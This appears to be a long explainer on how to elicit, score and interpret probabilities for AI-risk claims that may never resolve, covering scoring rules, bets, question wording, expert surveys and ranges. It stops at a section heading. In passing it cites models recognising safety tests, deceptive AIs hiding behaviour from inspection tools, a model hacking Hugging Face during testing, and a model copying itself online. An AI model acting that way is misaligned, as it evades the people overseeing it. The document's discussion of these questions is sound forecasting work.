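# Eliciting probabilities for claims about AI risk that may never resolve

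## What a probability means when no outcome will settle it

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) often put probabilities on claims that nobody will be able to check. The best known is the claim that AI will cause human extinction. If it is true, nobody will be left to check the forecast. Funders, researchers and governments still use such numbers. Most of the good methods forecasters have for testing a probability need an outcome, so these claims require other ways of asking the question and judging the answer.

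In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI developer Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), backed Coxon and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced the posts and called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views. It also explained that 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, but that to outsiders it sounded as if Boeing's head of safety had given one-in-ten odds that the next generation of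 aircraft would end in catastrophe.

In the press, Shendruk (2026) called this number "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, and Harford (2026) asked in *The problem with P(doom)* what a sensible estimate would look like. Insiders call such a figure "P(doom)", but as Scribner (2026) pointed out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others. Hubinger did specify the death of all humans, but ">10%" is only a lower bound, consistent with both 11% and 90%. Shendruk also changes the deadline, quoting it as "within the next decade" and a few lines later giving it as "by 2030".

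### Credences and scores

Hubinger's figure is a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim to express how strongly they believe it, not a measured frequency. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that the public takes an expert's percentage to imply evidence and a record of success, when these numbers come mostly from prior belief and judgement. Gold grants, however, that credences help people compare and update their beliefs.

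Shendruk contrasts extinction forecasts with the chance of rain and the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on physics and long records. The contrast is fair, but many useful probabilities fall somewhere in between. *How do we make uncertainty usable* gives the example of a company's bankruptcy. No single company can go bankrupt often enough to yield a frequency, yet investors still price the possibility. Unlike extinction forecasts, though, these estimates are eventually settled, and the investors who were wrong lose money.

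Forecasting tournaments score probabilities after claims resolve. A claim resolves when an agreed observation settles it as true or false. Organisers can then compute a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance might consider reporting 10%, 2% to seem level-headed, or 30% to seem vigilant.

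| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score, believing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | 0.0964 |
| 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| 30% | 0.4900 | 0.0900 | 0.1300 |

The last column weights the two scores by 10% and 90%. Honesty wins, and it wins for every belief $p$ and every alternative statement $q$, because the expected score works out as

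$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster cannot change the second term on the right, and the first is smallest when $q = p$. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating their real credence. The Brier score is one of several proper rules, and the choice between them can affect how forecasters rank. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes a case in which two proper rules rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders.

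The table also shows that forecasters have only a weak incentive to be honest about unlikely events. Someone who believes 10% but says 2% worsens their expected score by only 0.0064, and should expect a better score on that question nine times out of ten. The benefit of honesty shows up only over many resolved questions.

A good average score depends on two separate skills. One is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* (2022) gives the example that it should rain on about 20% of the days given a 20% chance of rain. The other skill is discrimination, telling likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 20 of 100 possible events happen. A forecaster who says 20% every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and has an average score of 0.16. A colleague says 80% for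 20 of the events, of which 16 happen, and 5% for the other 80, of which 4 happen. The colleague is also perfectly calibrated, and has an average score of 0.07.

A person's credences are coherent if they are consistent with each other under the rules of probability, and we can check this without knowing any outcomes. For example, someone who gives 10% to extinction from AI within ten years and 6% to extinction from AI within twenty has made a mistake, since the longer period includes the shorter one.

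### Why a claim may never resolve

The Brier score is not a proper scoring rule for questions about human extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction happened. If people are still alive in September 2036 to score Hubinger's question, a forecaster who said 0% will get a perfect score of 0, one who said 10% will get 0.01, and one who said 30% will get 0.09. For a forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is $p$ and reports $q$, the only part of the expected score that can ever be collected is $(1-p)q^2$. This is smallest at $q = 0$ whatever the forecaster believes, so a forecaster who cares only about the score should report 0%.

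Organisers can ask about disasters that would leave survivors, who could then check the forecasts. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, which may provide some evidence about the larger ones. How much is uncertain, because a system that could kill everyone might not first kill a thousand people. Organisers can also use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which this method did about as well as proper scoring.

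Some claims will resolve too late to be useful. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives the example that rapid advances in AI will cause major dislocation in white-collar work by about 2040. Economists will be able to check this in 2040, but a government that wants to prepare must act sooner. It also cannot rely much on forecasters' usual accuracy, which declines for questions several years ahead, according to an article in Lawfare. Forecasters can instead predict earlier signs of the outcome. In 2015 experts nominated three for this scenario, and the organisers asked for signs that would correlate strongly with the outcome but weakly with each other, so that each would add information. Forecasters can be scored on these signs within a few years, but linking the signs to the outcome still requires judgement, and even a forecaster who predicts every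 sign correctly may be wrong about 2040.

Other claims compare the world with one that never happened. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives a typical piece of reasoning: if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The arithmetic is a thousandth of a world population of just over eight billion. But the 0.1% is a difference between two probabilities, one with the mathematicians' work and one without, and history will run only one of them. (It is also about extinction, so it fails to resolve twice over.)

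A probability of doom is even harder to interpret if the forecaster doesn't state what policy it assumes. A reader's comment on the newsletter AI Snake Oil gives the example of an incoming asteroid. If people would certainly deflect it, the chance of extinction by asteroid is close to zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to deflect it. For AI, there is no natural probability "before human action" to use instead, because without human action there would be no AI. This is one reason the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, wants probabilities of doom to be conditional on what people do.

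Conditional questions are the main remedy. A forecaster might give a 12% chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 if governments sign no treaty and 7% if they do, and the organisers score whichever forecast applies. They can't check the five-point difference, because only one of the conditions will occur, and the difference may not be the treaty's effect. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, give the example of a health programme that works but that politicians adopt only when mortality is already high. Forecasters will correctly expect more deaths with the programme than without it. Similarly, governments might sign a treaty only after a bad scare. Choosing the policy at random would make the choice independent of the existing risk. A company could do that with two ways of supervising its AI systems, but governments won't decide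 on a treaty at random.

The last obstacle is that the words in a claim may have no agreed meaning. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a research group, asked readers of an online forum how far they agreed that most current evidence of misalignment comes from models role-playing a misaligned AI. A footnote in CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* defined role-playing as acting out a persona that the test setup suggests, or misunderstanding the task, rather than having goals that stay stable across contexts. One respondent called the question meaningless, arguing that chatbots, unlike people, have no separate modes for playing a role and being serious. Another asked whether people have such modes. Someone answered that people have genuine values which they keep in any role, and was asked what experiment could provide evidence either way.

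The claim that models' bad behaviour in tests is role-play is conceptual, meaning that its truth depends partly on how people understand its terms, so no agreed observation would settle it. Two researchers could read every transcript of every test, agree on what each model did, and still disagree about how much of it was role-play. Researchers can test the empirical part of the claim by removing the cues that suggest a villain's part, running the tests again, and counting how often the bad behaviour persists. Forecasters can predict that count and be scored on it. For the rest, a respondent can give one credence for each reading of "role-play", perhaps 70% if misunderstanding the task counts and 45% if it does not, because a single answer would hide how much the credence depends on the reading. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reported that its respondents had read terms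 such as "suffering" and "consciousness" differently, and that a vote in the middle of the scale could mean either a settled neutral view or no idea.

### Bets that cannot pay out

If a credence is not a frequency, its number needs another definition. The classic one, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti worked out in the 1920s and 1930s, uses the prices at which a person would bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the claim is true. A person's credence in the claim is 10% if they would buy the ticket for anything under 10 cents and sell it for anything over.

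The betting interpretation needs no repeated trials, so it suits one-off events. It also explains what is wrong with incoherent probabilities. The person who gave 10% to extinction within ten years and 6% to extinction within twenty would think it fair to buy the ten-year ticket for 10 cents and sell the twenty-year ticket for 6. This loses 4 cents immediately, and no outcome can win the money back, because whenever the ten-year ticket pays, the person must pay out the same amount on the twenty-year ticket.

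A bet can reveal how likely someone thinks a claim is only if the bet can be settled. A ticket that pays out on human extinction is worthless to its holder even if extinction happens, so everyone should sell it for whatever they can get, and the price they accept doesn't depend on how likely they think extinction is. A bet on a conceptual claim has no agreed judge, and a bet on the effects of a policy is refunded if nobody adopts the policy. Prediction markets have the same problem because they pay traders according to an outcome that someone can verify.

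A bet on extinction can partly work if the sceptic pays the pessimist first. The sceptic hands over $100 today, and the pessimist repays a larger sum in ten years if everyone is still alive. This is a loan that extinction cancels. Suppose the pessimist puts extinction at 10% and would ordinarily borrow at 4% a year, repaying $148 at the end. With a 10% chance of never having to repay, agreeing to repay $164 is about as attractive, which is an interest rate of roughly 5.1%. Hubinger's 10% therefore adds only about one percentage point of annual interest, which is easily lost among differences in how impatient people are or how likely they are to default.

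A probability still has a meaning when no outcome will settle it, because one can ask what someone would stake if an all-knowing judge settled the bet and they could spend the winnings. A person who says 10% is claiming to be as confident as they would be of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. However, the imaginary bet gives people no incentive to be honest, because nobody loses money by misreporting their probability.

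### What is left to judge a number by

Coherence is the easiest test to apply and rules out the least. Scribner reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts p(doom) at 99.99%, and that the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says 10% to 20% but calls all such figures gut feeling. Both could be coherent, as could someone who says one in a million. The test rules out more when people give many related probabilities, for several dates or for the separate steps of an argument, because there are more ways for the probabilities to be inconsistent.

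The reasons a person gives for a probability are often more informative than the number. Yudkowsky complains that people with the same number may have "wildly different models" of what will happen, and so disagree about what to do. Hubinger gave part of an argument by saying that there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to GDN Online, Hubinger also called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how AI systems might wipe people out. A critic can dispute the claim that there is no plan or ask for the missing steps, but can do little with ">10%" alone.

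A forecaster's record on questions that did resolve is also some evidence of how good their other forecasts are. Karger and colleagues would give weight to measures based on other people's judgements only where those measures have been shown to work, for instance by predicting things that can be checked. But a record is weak evidence about the accuracy of very small probabilities. Suppose someone says 1% on a hundred separate questions and none of the events happens. There is a 37% chance of that result if 1% was right, and a 90% chance if the true probability was 0.1%. Even a hundred questions can therefore barely distinguish two estimates that differ by a factor of ten. For judgements below 1%, Karger and colleagues suggest practice in simulated worlds. It is hard to check whether skill acquired there or on one-year questions carries over to forecasting extinction.

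That leaves agreement, which is worth most when people reach it independently. Coxon, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, a third researcher who joined in that night, had all worked at Anthropic, where they presumably heard many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of three people who had investigated separately. Agreement is also hard to produce. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament in which subject specialists and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much. At least one group must be far wrong, but no outcome will show which.

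## Writing the question and choosing the form of the answer

Forecasters may disagree partly because of how the question is asked. Two people who expect the same future will give different probabilities if they read a key word differently, and one person may answer differently if asked for a date instead of a percentage. Organisers can catch some of these problems before anyone makes a forecast.

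### Fifteen claims and how people read them

In July 2026 CaML, the group behind the claim about role-playing, published fifteen claims about AI alignment and asked people for their credence in each. A panel of 14 researchers (15 by one of CaML's counts) had already answered most of them in private. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum then cast 1,444 votes.

Five of the claims were about suffering and welfare: that current AIs can suffer, that if animals still exist after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do), their suffering will not persist, that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, that a model's wellbeing conflicts with its alignment, and that AIs which care more about one kind of being will care more about others. Seven were about research: that safety tests will become useless because models recognise them, that theories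 of consciousness will lead to an actionable understanding of AI consciousness, that deceptive AIs will be able to hide bad behaviour from tools that inspect their internals, that work on how language models learn is underrated, that at the margin research on AI suffering is worth more than research on AI consciousness, that work on risks of astronomical suffering is likewise worth more than work on extinction, and that this work on suffering is on track. The other three were the role-playing claim and the claims that trying to give AI good values is more likely to backfire than to help and that compassion should be among those values.

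CaML defined some of the terms in footnotes. A test is "useless" if its results should no longer count as evidence of how models behave outside tests, and an understanding is "actionable" if it is good enough to build consensus on policy. Each claim covered roughly the next two years unless otherwise stated. Comments on the forum show that the wording still left much room for misreading.

| Claim, shortened | What some respondents took it to mean | What CaML meant, or another respondent's reading |
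|---|---|---|
| Animal suffering will not persist | No animal will ever suffer | Suffering will fall so far that the problem is close to solved |
| Deceptive AIs will be able to hide bad behaviour | It will happen at least once | The tools will fail in the situations that matter most |
| Giving AI good values is likely to backfire | Aligned AI will turn out worse than unaligned AI | Teaching specific values is riskier than making AI accept correction |
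| Non-human suffering is neglected | Neglected relative to the amount of suffering | Neglected relative to how much most people care |

The claim about neglect divided the forum's readers more than any other, and CaML suspected that the two readings in the table explained some of the division. The responses to the claim about deceptive AIs are harder to interpret. On the forum 84% agreed with it, while the panel averaged only 0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. The panel may have had more faith in the tools, or more forum readers may have taken the claim to mean "at least once", a reading that one of them called overwhelmingly likely to be true.

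Vasco Grilo, a forum member, told CaML that answers "could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on definitions". Grilo could see AGI as having already arrived or as never arriving. For the claim about tests, Grilo wanted to know whether 90%, 99% or 99.9% of them had to become useless, whether these were today's tests or future ones, and how useless they had to be. Grilo advised sharpening each claim until Metaculus, a forecasting site with strict rules, would publish it, but granted that fewer people would then take part. Jonah Woodward of CaML agreed that there might be a trade-off between clarity and accessibility. Another respondent, Vakus Drake, had changed an answer "quite a lot" after reading what the organisers meant.

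*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026), the first round of the polls, deliberately left "robust alignment" undefined so that votes would also reflect how hard people think alignment is. This makes the discussion livelier, but readers of the results can't distinguish respondents who think the proposed method is weak from those who set a very high bar for "robust".

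The voting scale was ambiguous too. CaML told respondents that "% agree" was their credence, but the forum's scale ran from 100% disagree, through neutral, to 100% agree. Under CaML's instruction, a vote of "20% agree" means a credence of 20%. But in the first round Tidmarsh had explained that "30% disagree" would mean "probably not", which implies that "20% agree" means slightly better than even, or about 60%. A box for a number between 0 and 100 would have avoided the problem.

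### From slogan to test

To operationalise a claim is to restate it so that everyone would agree what counts as its being true. The role-playing claim shows what this costs. It began as a slogan:

> Most current evidence of misalignment is actually models role-playing a misaligned AI.

The slogan is highly relevant because people argue about it when they ask whether alarming test results should alarm them. But it gives no rule for what counts as evidence or how to weigh one piece against another. One respondent was open to the idea that a large body of evidence was role-play, but did not think that a model's hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, was. Another respondent called the model misaligned because it had committed crimes, and CaML replied that the hack fitted both explanations. The model, which was being tested for hacking, might have hacked the site to show its competence,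 or it might have been pursuing reward with no regard for the rules.

A more careful version fixes the list of evidence, the meaning of "most" and the meaning of "role-playing":

> More than half of the incidents of harmful behaviour that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported from safety tests in the first half of 2026 happened because the model was playing a role that the test suggested or had misunderstood the task.

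People who disagree about this statement at least disagree about the same incidents. But every incident now counts equally, so someone who thinks the Hugging Face hack outweighs fifty contrived laboratory scenarios could accept the statement and be no less worried. The statement also still can't resolve, because it depends on why the model acted as it did.

The last version replaces the reasons with something a laboratory can count:

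> An independent laboratory will draw 100 of these incidents at random and run each test 50 times as published and 50 times without the cues that suggest a villain's role. By the end of 2027 it will report that removing the cues at least halved the rate of harmful behaviour in more than 50 of the 100 tests.

Two people with opposite theories of role-play could both accept the laboratory's count. But a "yes", meaning that harmful behaviour fell when the cue was removed, is only weak evidence that the model was role-playing. Suppose the model has harmful goals of its own, and the cue was an email revealing where the password was. Deleting the email removes the opportunity as well as the hint, so harmful behaviour would fall even if the model wasn't role-playing. A model that has read thousands of stories about rogue machines may also play the part without any cue that the laboratory would notice,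 so behaviour that continues after the cue is removed could still be role-play.

A respondent can calculate how much they would still learn about the slogan from the test. Suppose they give the slogan, as they read it, a credence of 60%, and expect the laboratory to report "yes" with 80% probability if the slogan is true and 40% if it is false. Their forecast for a "yes" should then be $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 64\%$. A "yes" would raise their credence in the slogan to 75%, and a "no" would lower it to 33%. The test is therefore useful to them, but a respondent who put the two probabilities at 80% and 75% would learn almost nothing from it and should ask for a different one.

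Detailed rules also create problems. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a market on whether Ali Khamenei would be out of power as Iran's Supreme Leader. The rules counted him as out if anything prevented him from fulfilling his duties, which could arguably include being stuck in a lift for half an hour. A forecaster then has to estimate the chance that the market resolves on such a technicality as well as the chance of the event itself.

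Some vague claims lose less of their meaning when rewritten as precise questions. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list written in 2023 for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines how much labour AI has automated as how many fewer human hours it would take in a later year to produce the same output as people did in 2023. This definition keeps most of what people care about and handles awkward cases, such as a restaurant that replaces waiters with screens and a counter. However, finding the answer requires a small research project.

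The same list shows that background conditions need as much care as the event. One of its questions is how likely the first model trained with ten times the computation of GPT-4 is to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. Forecasters could assume the most typical amount of safety work and regulation, which is easier to think about, but each would assume a different amount. Averaging over every amount they consider possible has a clearer meaning but is much harder to do in one's head.

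### Letting a named judge decide

When nobody can write satisfactory rules for resolving a question, organisers can name a person or panel and ask forecasters to predict their judgment. Suppose that in 2000 someone had forecast that by 2020 a program could learn to play the board game Othello at a superhuman level by playing only against itself. The technology of 2020 was very probably good enough, but if nobody bothered to build the program, the forecast would be scored as wrong under a strict rule. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteer researchers with technical expertise in AI, formed to rule on such cases. Forecasters would predict whether the council would be at least 95% confident that the program could have been built.

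Having a council of judges decide the answer works when the judges will know something on the resolution date that forecasters don't know today, such as what the technology of 2020 can do. It works much less well for claims that stay uncertain. *AI safety forecasting questions* asks how much risk of extinction or permanent takeover comes from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's. It notes that using a council for this question "defeats the point a bit", since the council might know no more than the forecasters.

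The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT) used a single judge for AGI. It asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar and the tournament's organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute report median forecasts of 1%, 20.5% and 74.8% from superforecasters, and 3%, 45.5% and 85% from experts. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would turn 127 in 2100, so forecasters presumably took his name to mean any competent judge.

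The institute also asked about advanced AI in other ways, partly in a survey after the tournament. The superforecasters' answers depended heavily on what had to happen:

| What has to happen | Deadline | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2050 | 20.5% |
| One system passes four listed tests, including a two-hour Turing test and learning a difficult video game | 2060 | 50% |
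| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or changes the world as profoundly | 2070 | 13% |
| World output in one year beats its previous record by more than 15% | 2070 | 3.8% |

If Bostrom affirming AGI and machines replacing human labour were the same event, the first and third rows would be incoherent, because the later deadline has the lower probability. Some of the difference may have other causes, since the groups overlapped only partly and the later survey offered no reward for accuracy. Still, Bostrom could reasonably affirm AGI long before machines could replace all workers. A newspaper that reported any one of these rows as "the chance of AGI" would mislead its readers.

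When a judge resolves a question, a forecast is the forecaster's probability that the judge will say yes, so it depends on both their credence in the claim and their opinion of the judge. Suppose Ann gives AGI a 20% chance of existing by some date, and thinks the judge has a 70% chance of saying yes if it exists and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Her forecast is $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 18\%$. Ben gives AGI only a 5% chance, but he thinks the judge is easily impressed and has a 90% chance of saying yes if it exists and a 15% chance if it doesn't. His forecast is about 19%, almost the same as Ann's, although their credences differ by a factor of four. Organisers can separate credence in the claim from opinion of the judge by also asking forecasters how likely the judge is to say no if the claim is true and yes if it is false.

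Prediction-market users have taken this approach further by appointing themselves as judges. Manifold's *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026* adds "according to me" to its title. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when a false report would satisfy its overseers. The market's creator promised to resolve it "no" if someone found a practical solution, the problem proved easy or unnecessary to solve, or researchers moved on to a much simpler part of it. In unclear cases, the creator would consult alignment researchers and put the spirit of the question above the letter.

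A trader asked what would happen if the problem was still unsolved but the creator no longer thought it central to alignment. The creator would resolve the market "no" in that case, but only on strong evidence and with extra deference to people who still thought it central. At one point, traders put the chance of a "yes" at 74%. The other 26% included both the chance that the problem would be solved and the chance that the creator would stop thinking it central, so a funder could not work out the chance of a solution from the price.

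Manifold's *Does hidden interpolation explain >25% of AI progress?* (2025) depends even more on one person's opinion. The claim is that much of AI's apparent progress comes from training data that contain close paraphrases of the test questions. The market resolves according to whether its creator believes, at the end of 2026, that this explains more than a quarter of the progress since 2023. The creator put the share at 35% in December 2025 and invited traders to model the creator's views as well as AI. The price was nevertheless 43%, so traders thought it more likely than not that the creator's estimate would fall below the threshold. The price is informative if the creator is well informed and will look at new evidence, but it would be less so if traders could win by arguing with the creator.

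### What the wording and format do to the answers

Even a well-defined question can produce a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by wording or answer format rather than content. The best evidence of this for questions about AI comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), whose 2023 round surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that random subsets of respondents received different versions of many questions. Because the assignment was random, large differences between the groups must come from the versions.

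One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until each. The other half saw three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. Respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had found the same pattern. The combined forecast moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, a shift that made news but was smaller than the 17-year gap between the two formats.

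Grace and colleagues combined the two formats to get their published date of 2047. That is a sensible compromise, but what researchers believe may not lie halfway between the answers the two formats produce. Anyone comparing two surveys should first check that both used the same format.

An even larger gap appeared between the answers about jobs and those about tasks. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. But jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. They point out that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Also, the people asked about occupations had first predicted dates for truck drivers, surgeons,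 shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking hard about the job that is most difficult to automate may well lead people to give a later date.

The survey used four wordings to ask about extinction. All respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent in the groups asked about extinction also saw one of three direct questions.

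| Wording | Share giving at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, as one of five that add up to 100% | 38% | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same | 51% | 10% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 41% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the third row should not be higher than the second. The difference of four percentage points is small enough to be chance, since different people answered the two questions. But it fits a well-known pattern in which people judge a story with a specific cause to be more likely than the general event that includes it. It is more surprising that the top row is the lowest of the four, because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and respondents were told to assume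 that the machines will exist, both of which should raise the answer. Having to assign probabilities to the other outcomes may have reminded people that things could also turn out well or merely badly.

The median doubles from 5% to 10% between the second and third rows, although the share of respondents giving at least 10% rises by only four points. This happens because so many respondents choose round numbers. When answers cluster at 5% and 10%, the median has to be one or the other, and a few percent of respondents can change which one it is. The share above a threshold is steadier, but readers need to know whether it includes people who answered exactly 10%.

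### Very small probabilities and round numbers

The answer format matters most when the probability is small. The median superforecaster in the XPT gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. On a form that accepts only whole percentages, that person would have to choose between 0, which removes the risk from every later calculation, and 1%, which is 2.6 times their estimate. For someone who believes the chance is one in a million, the closest available answer is 0.

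An alternative to asking for a percentage is to ask for "1 in X" and show some familiar rare risks beside the answer box, such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this on members of the public. Those who answered in this format gave probabilities of extinction several orders of magnitude lower than those who answered in percentages.

Either format could bias the answers. Percentages may make people exaggerate, but a list of very rare events, such as being killed by lightning, can suggest that the right answer is very small, even though those events have little to do with AI. The experiment shows that many people have no stable credence on the subject for a survey to measure. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that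 "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. Organisers can at least show people their answers in the other format, telling someone who wrote 2% that this is 1 in 50, and let them revise. If answers in the two formats still differ a thousandfold, the organisers should publish both.

Rounding loses information even when the forecasters are good. When the psychologist Barbara Mellers rounded superforecasters' answers to the nearest 5%, their scores on resolved questions got worse. If a forecaster's true credence in a claim is 3%, rounding it to 5% overstates the risk by two-thirds, although a two-point change would hardly matter at 60%.

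Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found in the 1990s that people often answer 50% to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea. If 19 people put the probability of extinction at 1% and a twentieth answers 50% for this reason, the average is 3.45%, more than three times the other 19 people's estimate. A follow-up question asking whether 50% means "equally likely" or "I don't know" takes a few seconds to answer. It would have helped in CaML's polls, where neutral votes could not be distinguished from uncertain ones.

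### Ranges, and numbers that are not probabilities

Some respondents want to say that they don't know. Grilo thought that the moral importance of a shrimp, compared with a human's, might be anything from a trillionth to 1, and said that "basically no clue" described this view better than any average would. If someone spreads their credence evenly across those twelve orders of magnitude, the median is a millionth and the mean is about 0.036. If a survey records only one number, that person's answer could therefore differ by a factor of about 36,000 depending on whether they report the median or the mean.

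A range works well when a question asks for a quantity or a date. The XPT's superforecasters expected an AI system to pass the four tests in 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. Readers can take this to mean roughly a 5% chance that it happens before 2035 and a 5% chance that it happens after 2120, and organisers can score the forecast once a system passes.

A range around the probability of a single event, such as "2% to 30%", is less clear. The forecaster may expect to settle somewhere in that range after more research, or may be reporting the views of colleagues. Philosophers and statisticians who defend imprecise probabilities use a range to mean that the evidence doesn't single out any number in it. In the bets from the previous section, a forecaster who means this would buy a $1 ticket on the event for less than 2 cents, sell it for more than 30 cents, and refuse to trade at prices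 in between.

A range can be an honest forecast, but it is harder to act on than a single number. Suppose a safety measure is worth adopting only if the risk is above 10%. A forecast of 15% supports adopting it, but a forecast of 2% to 30% leaves the decision open. The user must add a rule, such as acting on the highest figure, and that rule may then affect the decision more than the forecast does. New evidence can widen the range. If the forecaster learns something three times as likely in worlds heading for disaster as in others, the bottom of the range rises from 2% to about 6% and the top from 30% to about 56%, which widens the range from 28 points to about 50. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for a range without first picking a number from it.

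*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes measuring ignorance separately. Say you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, the share of the die you haven't seen.

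For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% between confidence that it will happen ($C$), confidence that it won't ($N$) and ignorance ($I$). Belief is $C$, Plausibility is $C + I$, and Lohn calculates the probability as $C/(C+N)$, which leaves ignorance out. Lohn applies this to two groups in an earlier study whose probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI were 0.1% and 25%. Nobody asked them about their ignorance, so the figures below are invented to show what is possible:

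| | $C$ | $N$ | $I$ | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

The probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but the groups agree exactly on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe. They disagree about the evidence against it and how much anyone knows. If this were the real situation, the two sides could stop arguing about whether AI is dangerous and examine the sceptics' reasons for thinking it safe. Lohn therefore suggests that policymakers continue to ask for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

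Turning the answers back into one number can give very different results depending on small changes in the answers or the choice of conversion. The concerned group's 25% depends on the ratio between two tiny quantities, so raising their $C$ by a tenth of a percentage point, to 0.0015, increases the probability to 50%. Another standard conversion splits the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe. It puts the sceptics at 25% and the concerned at 50%, which shrinks the 250-fold disagreement to twofold even though nobody has changed their mind.

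Combining experts' answers has the same weakness. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's 100% is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, Dempster's rule, a common method, gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. This is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats the experts as two independent sources of evidence for safety. Yager's rule instead counts their conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that experts may be less accurate with these quantities than with probabilities, which they have practised more.

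## Choosing whom to ask

Even when a question is well written, the choice of whom to ask can change the result severalfold. In 2023 published AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. In February 2026 people who lead work on AI safety gave a median of 25% to a slightly different question, and neither group is obviously the right one to ask.

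### Researchers who build AI

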